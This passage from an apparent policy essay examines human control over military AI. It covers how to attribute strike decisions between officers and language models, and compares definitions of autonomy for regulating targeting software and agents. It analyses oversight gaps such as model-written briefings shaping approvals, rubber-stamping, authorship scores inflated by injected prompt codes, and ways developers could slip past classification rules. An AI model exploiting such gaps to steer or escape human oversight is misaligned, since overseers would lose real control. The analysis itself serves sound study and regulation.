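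*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measures of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had over a partly automated car. The same approach would suit military exercises, as long as nobody treated the questionnaire answers as proof of control. The commander who spent an hour choosing between three ways to destroy one bridge would probably have reported feeling fully in control.

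### When the model also wrote the briefing

Suppose a language model recommends striking a depot. Earlier that day, the officer who must approve the strike read a background briefing on the enemy's supplies that the same model had written. The strike file doesn't mention this. Each method of attributing the decision can then give the wrong result, even if its calculations are correct.

If the officer departs from the noon recommendations 20 per cent of the time, the entropy formula could give her a share of 0.72. But if she departs from them only when the model's morning briefings favoured the opposite choice, the model determined those decisions too, and her true share is 0. Douer and Meyer's general formula covers this case because it counts everything the machine contributed, not just its final recommendation. An analyst would still need to know that the briefings should be counted as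 part of the machine's contribution.

The measure for single decisions has the same problem. If either the briefing or the recommendation alone would make a reader 70 per cent sure that the sheds hold ammunition, the officer scores 0.5 when the analyst treats the briefing as the officer's own information and 0 when the analyst attributes it to the model.

Chockler and Halpern's method gives the model and the officer a score of 1/2 each if either the model's recommendation or the officer's own proposal would have been enough to nominate the depot. The model scores 1 if the briefing led her to make the proposal, but only when the analyst has drawn the link from the briefing to the officer.

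Tracking may be the hardest condition to apply here, because the model can respond perfectly to the officer's reasons when it supplied them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails the tracing condition to a person acting under manipulation or indoctrination, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own. A briefing is not brainwashing, but the comparison shows that an investigator would have to find out where the officer's reasons came from.

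Researchers studying AI-assisted writing have run into the same difficulty. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) tested a score that Xie and colleagues had proposed for how much of a text is the person's. The score is the fraction of a text's unpredictability that the person's prompt removes. It is almost the reverse of Douer and Meyer's formula, which uses the uncertainty that remains after the machine's output.

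Amin and colleagues inflated the score by adding eight meaningless codes to a prompt and having the model copy them. The codes are very hard to predict without the prompt and very easy to predict with it, so they count heavily towards the human's share. The researchers used seven models and 300 news items, and scored the same texts with and without the codes in the recorded prompt. Including the codes raised the score in every case, by 32 to 51 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. One model's articles averaged 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the whole prompt and 15 per cent when it had only the part a user would visibly have typed.

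Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on any score calculated from a transcript alone. In a transcript, a prompt that a person composed looks identical to one that she pasted from a model's earlier answer. If her contribution was *c* in the first case and 0 in the second, an evaluator must still give both the same score, which will be wrong by at least *c*/2 in one of them. A more capable evaluator would do no better, because the missing fact is not in the transcript. For the officer with the breakfast briefing, whose score is either 0.5 or 0, the error is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

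This is a worst case. If investigators knew that officers in a headquarters nearly always write their own prompts, their estimates could be accurate on average. The experiments also used news articles and scientific abstracts, not military files. But the problem can arise without any cheating, because ordinary prompts routinely contain templates, retrieved passages and pasted text.

Other researchers have looked for better evidence of what the person added. *Value Over Language Model* (2026) measures what an author contributed beyond what a model could have produced unprompted. In the depot example, an officer would get credit for reporting washing on a line outside a shed, but not for repeating that depots are valuable targets. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool that uses logs of a whole collaboration to measure how far the AI shaped the user's goals. A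 commander may write his own guidance after reading a model's summary of the enemy's weak points, just as a student may type every word of an essay whose thesis came from a chatbot.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, questions whether contributions should be stated as percentages at all. It argues that a percentage has no stable meaning unless the quantity being measured is specified, and that contributions can depend on each other. It favours describing who did what. The worked examples here support that view. "The officer's share was 0.72" is informative only if the reader also knows which outcomes, machine outputs and cases went into the calculation. With those stated, a number can still help compare two ways of organising the same headquarters.

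### Influence is not the same as responsibility

A person's causal influence on a strike does not determine whether he is morally or legally responsible for it. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility, which their formula measures, from role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone. A commander can have the sole duty to approve strikes but almost no influence over which ones the software proposes.

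*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, after an accident, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. But they needed to know the water level and had no direct indicator of it, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, American coverage also focused on the pilots, who had responded wrongly to a stall. But ice had blocked the airspeed sensors,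 the autopilot had disconnected, and the stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became extreme and resumed when a pilot began to correct it. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because they had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already assigned the fault to its manufacturer by the time the public heard about the overdoses.

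Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and she does not claim that the operators were blameless. Her work gives reason to distrust early accounts that blame the last person to touch the controls. It does not justify assuming that the machine was at fault, and in the Minab case the evidence still points mainly to human failures.

*Value Over Language Model* describes a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers consistently gave an AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. If people judged strikes the same way, they would overestimate how much the approving officer had decided.

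The law divides responsibility differently from any of these scores. Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Some courts divide damages in proportion to fault, and Douer and Meyer think their measures might help with that. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and the capacity to act otherwise, so a court could not convict an officer just because her approval was decisive, and it should not acquit a commander just because his share was 0.02.

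Someone can be at fault for the human share of a decision being low. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, a commander who gives his staff 20 seconds for each name has decided in advance that their approvals will contribute very little. A measure taken at the moment of approval would record the staff's small contribution but might leave out the commander's altogether.

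### The records that attribution requires

The methods need different evidence, and none of them could work from only a transcript of the final exchange between an officer and a model.

| Method | Records it needs | Effect of an unrecorded model-written briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Douer and Meyer: uncertainty left by the machine | Many decisions made under stable conditions, including cases the machine did not recommend, and every machine output the officer received | Decisions that the model prompted appear to be the officer's |
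| Douer and Meyer: a single decision | The officer's evidence, the machine's evidence, the reliability of each, and the value placed on each outcome | The model's evidence counts as the officer's |
| Chockler and Halpern: degree of responsibility | Which outputs depended on which others, and what would have happened if each had been different | One common cause looks like several independent ones |
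| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking and tracing | Prompts, documents and the model version, so that staff can repeat the run; also who understood the system and who answered for it | The model appears to respond to reasons that it supplied |

The most valuable addition to ordinary logs would be the origin of each document. If a file recorded whether a person or a model wrote each paragraph, and from which sources, an investigator could correctly count the breakfast briefing as the human's contribution or the model's. Amin and colleagues recommend authenticated logs and revision histories for the same purpose in written work, but warn that these records alone do not determine what a contribution was worth. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people who work with robot swarms, derives three requirements from the tracing condition: logs of actions, a clear division of roles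 and competence, and technical literacy among the people involved. Logs can meet only the first requirement.

Logs should also show the order of events, because an opinion an officer recorded before reading any of the model's output is better evidence of her own judgement than one recorded afterwards. No system will capture every influence on a decision, since officers talk in corridors and remember what they read last week. Detailed monitoring can also make the logs less reliable, because staff who know that software times their reading may leave files open without looking at them.

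An exercise could measure some of what logs don't record. A headquarters could randomly give half of its officers the model's briefing and the other half the original reports, then ask them all to judge the same recommendations. If 80 per cent of the first group approved the depot as a target and only 50 per cent of the second did, reading the briefing instead of the reports would have changed the decision for about three officers in ten, though nobody could tell which ones.

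## Rival ways of defining autonomy

With good enough records, a headquarters could estimate how much its officers contributed to its strikes. But a treaty, a purchasing rule or a contract has to classify a system before anyone uses it, and most of them still do so by the tasks the system performs. Researchers and officials have suggested several other ways. Four uses, each drawn from an earlier example, make it possible to compare them:

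- **Radar-hunting munition.** An early Harpy finds and attacks radars by simple tracking, without machine learning.
- **List approved in seconds.** A program like Lavender scores people, and an officer approves each name after 20 seconds.
- **Strike options.** A language model turns the commander's aim into three plans, and the commander takes an hour to choose one.
- **Agent directing drones.** An officer tells an agent to stop a convoy. The agent picks the lorries and sends each drone its orders. The officer can watch and can shut everything down, but approves nothing.

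The task-based definitions cover the munition and the agent, and leave out the list and the strike options.

### Separate rules for decision support

The most modest proposal keeps the task test for weapons and adds a second set of rules for software that informs decisions. Blanchard and Bruun give the reasons for such a split in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (SIPRI, 2025). An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made in general terms beforehand. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks him unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software does harm only if someone acts on it.

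The two therefore need different precautions. Limits on area, duration and type of target make a weapon safer, but they don't help an officer who is reading a misleading summary. She needs to be able to challenge, correct or ignore the software's output. Her headquarters needs to check that output at set points in the targeting cycle and make someone responsible for weighing it against other intelligence. Such rules would, for the first time, cover the list and the strike options without classifying either as a weapon.

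Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways for states to proceed:

- **Add decision support to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.** Delegates there have a decade of experience with machines in targeting. But the talks avoid singling out AI, so they could miss the problems peculiar to it. They would also have to choose between covering only the few programs closest to weapons and covering so many that the discussion became superficial.
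- **Start a process for decision support alone.** This could be a working group in Geneva, or part of the wider talks on military AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee or at the international REAIM summits. It would take time and money, and might produce rules that contradict those for weapons.
- **Rely on general principles for all military AI.** These are flexible, but probably too vague to affect how an officer checks a target file.

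In June 2025 no international forum was devoted to decision support. Blanchard and Bruun urge states to consider creating one, though they think any of the three approaches is defensible and the choice depends on political appetite. National legislatures can make separate rules for decision support without waiting for a forum. A US Senate bill would do so by barring the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

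The weak point is the boundary between the two sets of rules. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the target by itself, so one battery could switch between the two sets of rules in an afternoon. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any distinction has to depend on how a force has set up and connected the system, and on who can authorise what. They also warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations turns decision support into a "de facto" autonomous weapon. If the rules for weapons were stricter, an army would have a reason to keep a token approval step. If the rules for decision support were strict too, it could call the software an intelligence archive, much as Israel's military already describes Lavender as a database.

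### Modern AI that advises on lethal force

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would remove that boundary. They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, the system needs modern AI, such as a neural network, to work, and that AI brings risks of its own, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, at least one of the system's AI capabilities contributes to or advises on decisions about lethal force, "with or without human oversight".

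With those last five words, a person's approval would no longer exclude a system from the definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that armed drones qualify, as do Lavender, Project Maven and Defense Llama, a military language model from Scale AI. They leave out the early Harpy because they think older rules are adequate for a weapon that tracks its targets in a simple and predictable way. So their criteria cover the list, the strike options and the agent, but not the munition.

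The case for this approach is that a neural network fails in the same ways whether or not a person approves its output. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and a commander may defer to bad planning advice. Both problems call for testing in conditions unlike the training data and for monitoring after deployment. The Pentagon's directive requires a new review after a substantial change, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that it doesn't explain what counts as substantial for a model that developers keep retraining. They want a voluntary group of states to set and keep revising testing standards, while each government tests its own systems. They would also ban AI that gives orders to human soldiers, which would stop the agent from commanding a platoon but still allow it to command drones.

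Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their definition behaviour-based, yet its first criterion is about how engineers built the system. A program that scored people with a fixed formula could produce the same list as Lavender, subject to the same 20-second check, and still fall outside the definition. A contractor could also add a simple backup program and argue that the neural network was no longer necessary. The second criterion also has a gap, because a model that condenses forty reports to a page arguably doesn't advise on the use of force, even if its summary removes twenty-five sites from consideration. The category's name, "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", is also odd for a program that writes reports. States that wanted a narrow definition in Geneva would probably reject the category for its name alone.

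### Britain's test of understanding intent

The UK Ministry of Defence once defined autonomy by what a machine could understand. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to bring about a desired result, choosing among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. An automated system, by contrast, followed preset rules, so anyone who knew them could predict its output. The ministry wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and were "not likely to be for many years, if at all".

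This test has some merit. A Harpy is in some ways like a trap, since its makers decided in advance what would trigger it. A machine that receives a goal and works out for itself what to attack does much more of the commander's job. The British definition was about that discretion, which a list of tasks such as "select" and "engage" describes poorly.

Critics thought the test was too demanding to be useful. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, said in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that under it, autonomous weapons were technologically infeasible for the foreseeable future. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a parliamentary inquiry, suggested that the ministry presumably had this definition in mind when it promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. If so, the promise did not require the ministry to give anything up. Watts, in *Written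 Evidence (AIW0014)*, sent to the same inquiry in April 2023, added that the wording differed from the definitions of many other states, which made it harder for Britain to lead the international debate. He recommended moving towards the American definition.

By then the ministry had withdrawn the manual. The government's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* lists *UK Air Power* as its replacement, and Watts points out that the new document still says Britain has no intention of developing armed autonomous aircraft. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, November 2026) raised concerns about human control in Britain's current targeting plans. Whether those plans conflict with the promise in *UK Air Power* depends on the definition of autonomy behind it. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from POST, Parliament's science office, found no agreed definition,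 although the defence ministry's laboratory had begun to tie the term to the use of AI.

Language models have since weakened the objection that no machine could pass the test. The model in the bridge example worked from a higher-level aim, chose between alternatives and proposed targets that the commander had not mentioned. The British definition also allowed that human oversight "may still be present", so the commander's approval would not by itself have excluded the model. A model that only drafts plans might still fail because it takes no action to bring about the result, but the agent with the drones does act. The test would therefore class the agent as autonomous and the Harpy as automated, whereas a task-based definition treats them alike.

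A government that wanted to avoid the label would dispute the word "understanding". In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have no model of the world and only generate the most plausible next words. On that view, no language model could meet the definition, however good its plans were. The government could also point to the models' mistakes on the benchmark for mission analysis.

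Evaluators could avoid the philosophical questions by testing performance. They could change one fact and run the model again, as a headquarters could to check the tracking condition. This would make the British definition usable, but somebody would have to set the pass mark.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They distinguish five levels by the user's role:

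1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any point.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for knowledge and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential step.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

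This scheme is attractive because it doesn't require a list of tasks. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, because developers can build the same model into an agent that consults its user at every stage or into one that runs alone. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If a developer added a tool, the certificate would need renewing.

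Certificates could give a headquarters an occasion to reassess software when its job changes, which the Pentagon's directive does not. That depends on which prompt changes would make a certificate lapse. If only changes to the developer's standing instructions did, nobody would notice when a staff officer switched from requesting summaries to requesting target rankings. If changes to her own prompts counted too, the certificate might lapse several times a day.

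To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it without help, then gradually increase a user's involvement until the agent reached a pass mark. The result depends heavily on that mark. An agent that met 62 per cent of the requirements on every task unaided would be rated at the observer level with a pass mark of 60, but at a lower level with a pass mark of 70.

Feng and colleagues wrote for civilian developers, and their running example is a report on the economic effects of generative AI. Their scheme would newly cover every agent in a headquarters, because it doesn't require a weapon. The user is an observer with both the munition and the agent with the drones, and the officer with the list is an approver. The strike options could fall at several levels, depending on how much the staff officer discussed and changed them.

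The level doesn't show how good an approval is. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and one who spends an hour are both approvers. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. They concede that when a simple approval is enough to let an agent do something dangerous, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

Their definition of a user as whoever makes the initial request creates a bigger loophole. In a headquarters, that person is usually a staff officer, not the commander who approves the strike. If the officer works closely with the agent, the agent gets a low autonomy level even if the commander signs without reading. The user can also be another AI, so a contractor could truthfully describe a planning agent as a level 2 collaborator when its only collaborator was another AI agent.

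### Assessing each capability

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, would assess individual capabilities rather than label whole systems. Armed forces classify weapons by munition, means of delivery or purpose, and designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. A single drone might plan its own route, which few people object to, and also use facial recognition to find people to attack, which is much more controversial. Conn and colleagues also warn that a debate about autonomous weapons can overlook decision support, which may greatly increase civilian deaths while people remain formally in charge.

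They propose a public international database that lists each autonomous capability with its uses, programming methods and known risks. The developers of a particular system would keep a longer record that includes outside inputs such as users' prompts, the training operators need, and how one capability might affect another. The developers would update this record if the intended use changed. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where collision investigators look for faults and the people responsible throughout an aircraft's life, including its design and certification.

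This approach would extend to the list and the strike options, and it would describe the agent with the drones better than a single label can. The record would have separate entries for interpreting orders, recognising lorries and assigning drones. It would also have to show how a misreading of "stop the convoy" could carry over into recognising lorries and assigning drones.

A developer could get round the database by dividing a risky task into ones that look harmless, such as "retrieve reports", "summarise" and "sort by relevance", which together can be used to nominate a target. The entry on how capabilities interact is supposed to reveal this, but the developer writes it, and Conn and colleagues expect most of these records to stay confidential or secret. A general-purpose model is also hard to enter, because there is no natural point at which to stop listing its uses. And a high-risk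 entry has no consequences unless another rule sets them, so the database could inform regulation but not replace it.

### Naming the system instead of "AI"

Wood and colleagues make a related complaint about the word "AI", which covers so many things that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. They want researchers and regulators to name the particular system and the task it performs.

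The military uses surveyed by Wood and colleagues raise different concerns. A South Korean anti-tank missile can capture targets by itself in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. That is only about nine hours of film at 24 frames per second, so the main worry is whether the missile is reliable. Lavender, which recommends people as targets, raises the further worry that officers can hand over the burden of deciding who may be killed. Wood and colleagues see few problems with GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool based on a language model that mostly finds policy documents. Any single rule for "military AI" would be too strict for GAMECHANGER or too weak for Lavender.

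The advice is about how to write rules, so it covers nobody by itself. A legislature that followed it might pass one rule for target-recommendation software and another for language models in planning, which would cover the list and the strike options. Rules this specific are easier to apply and test, but they go out of date quickly, a problem that task-based definitions were meant to avoid. A change of name can also be enough to escape them, since software that recommends "points of interest" may not count as recommending targets.

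General-purpose models are the hardest case here too. The term "large language model" refers to a technology rather than a job, and the same model that searches policy documents in one office could draft strike plans in the next. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that one kind of system can contain another, and that the context of use usually matters more than the system does. But they leave context aside for reasons of length, even though it is most of the problem for a model whose job changes with the prompt.

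### The four uses compared

| Approach | Radar-hunting munition | List approved in seconds | Strike options | Agent directing drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task test alone | Autonomous | Not covered | Not covered | Autonomous |
| Task test with separate rules for decision support | Weapon rules | Decision-support rules | Decision-support rules | Weapon rules |
| Modern AI that advises on lethal force | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
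| Britain's former test | Automated | Automated | Disputable | Autonomous, if performance proves understanding |
| Levels by user's role | Observer | Approver | Anything from collaborator to approver | Observer |
| Each capability assessed | Entry for recognising radars | Entry for scoring people | Entries for drafting and ranking plans | Several entries, and one for how they interact |
| Specific system named | Anti-radar weapon | Target-recommendation software | Language model for planning | Language model controlling a swarm |
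| Law of war alone | Commander bound | Commander bound | Commander bound | Commander bound |

The approaches differ most on the munition. It is a standard example of an autonomous weapon under the task test, but it is too simple to count under the British test or the one based on modern AI. If a state replaced the task test with either of those, its rules would cover software that people supervise but no longer cover a weapon that nobody supervises. Keeping the task test and adding rules for decision support avoids this problem.

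The list would get the same label in every row if the officer spent an hour on each name, reading the original intelligence, instead of 20 seconds. Some of the approaches could lead to rules about how she checks the names, but her checking doesn't affect how any of them classifies the system. The law of war does treat the 20-second check and the hour-long one differently, because it concerns what people do rather than what kind of machine they have.

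### The argument that existing law is enough

On one view, the search for a definition is a distraction. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties belong to people, who cannot transfer them to a machine, and Blanchard and Bruun confirm that this is as true of decision support as of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI accordingly discusses autonomous weapons, decision support and cyber operations under the same body of law. A commander who approves a named target without any real attempt to verify it cannot excuse himself by proving that his software was not an autonomous weapon. A new definition might even do damage if armed forces assumed that anything outside it was allowed.

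As an account of who is responsible for a particular strike, including the one on the Minab school, this is hard to fault.

Relying on commanders' duties is less effective at preventing bad strikes, because the duties apply to each attack and outsiders can usually judge whether a commander met them only afterwards, if the records survive. The Pentagon's senior review, a treaty ban and a clause in a supplier's contract are all meant to take effect earlier. Each needs wording that settles which systems it covers. Without such wording, an official cannot tell which of a thousand programs to send for review, and a company cannot tell whether a customer has broken its terms.

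Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. An autonomous munition plainly qualifies, but it is unclear whether planning software does. The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon is a means of warfare, and that software that influences how forces use their weapons is part of a method. Blanchard and Bruun report that states have not yet addressed the question systematically. If the ICRC is right, a model that drafts strike options already needs a legal review, without any new definition of autonomy.

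The law also leaves open how far a commander may rely on a machine. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether acting on probabilities weakens the duty to consider the circumstances of each attack. The word "feasible" makes this worse, because a staff can feasibly read the intelligence behind each of ten proposed targets a day, but not behind each of a thousand. Unless some other rule limits the pace, faster software could lower the standard of care a commander can meet.

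Scrutiny can also depend on how much people rely on a system, instead of on a definition of autonomy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". The officials who own the risk must judge the evidence for that confidence throughout the system's life. Under this rule, a model used to draft leave rosters would need little evidence, but it would need a great deal once officers used it to rank ammunition stores. This suits general-purpose models better than any fixed label, because the evidence required increases as people rely on the model more. But the document provides no scale of dependability, and the rule works only if somebody notices that reliance has increased.

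A more concrete trigger would be a program's output entering a target file or strike plan. Staff could check for that without deciding whether the program was autonomous, understood anything or was even AI. This trigger would cover the list and the strike options, while the task test could continue to cover the munition and the drones. An officer could still bypass it unintentionally by reading a model's summary and later writing the file herself, so the rule would have to cover what she had read as well as what she pasted in.
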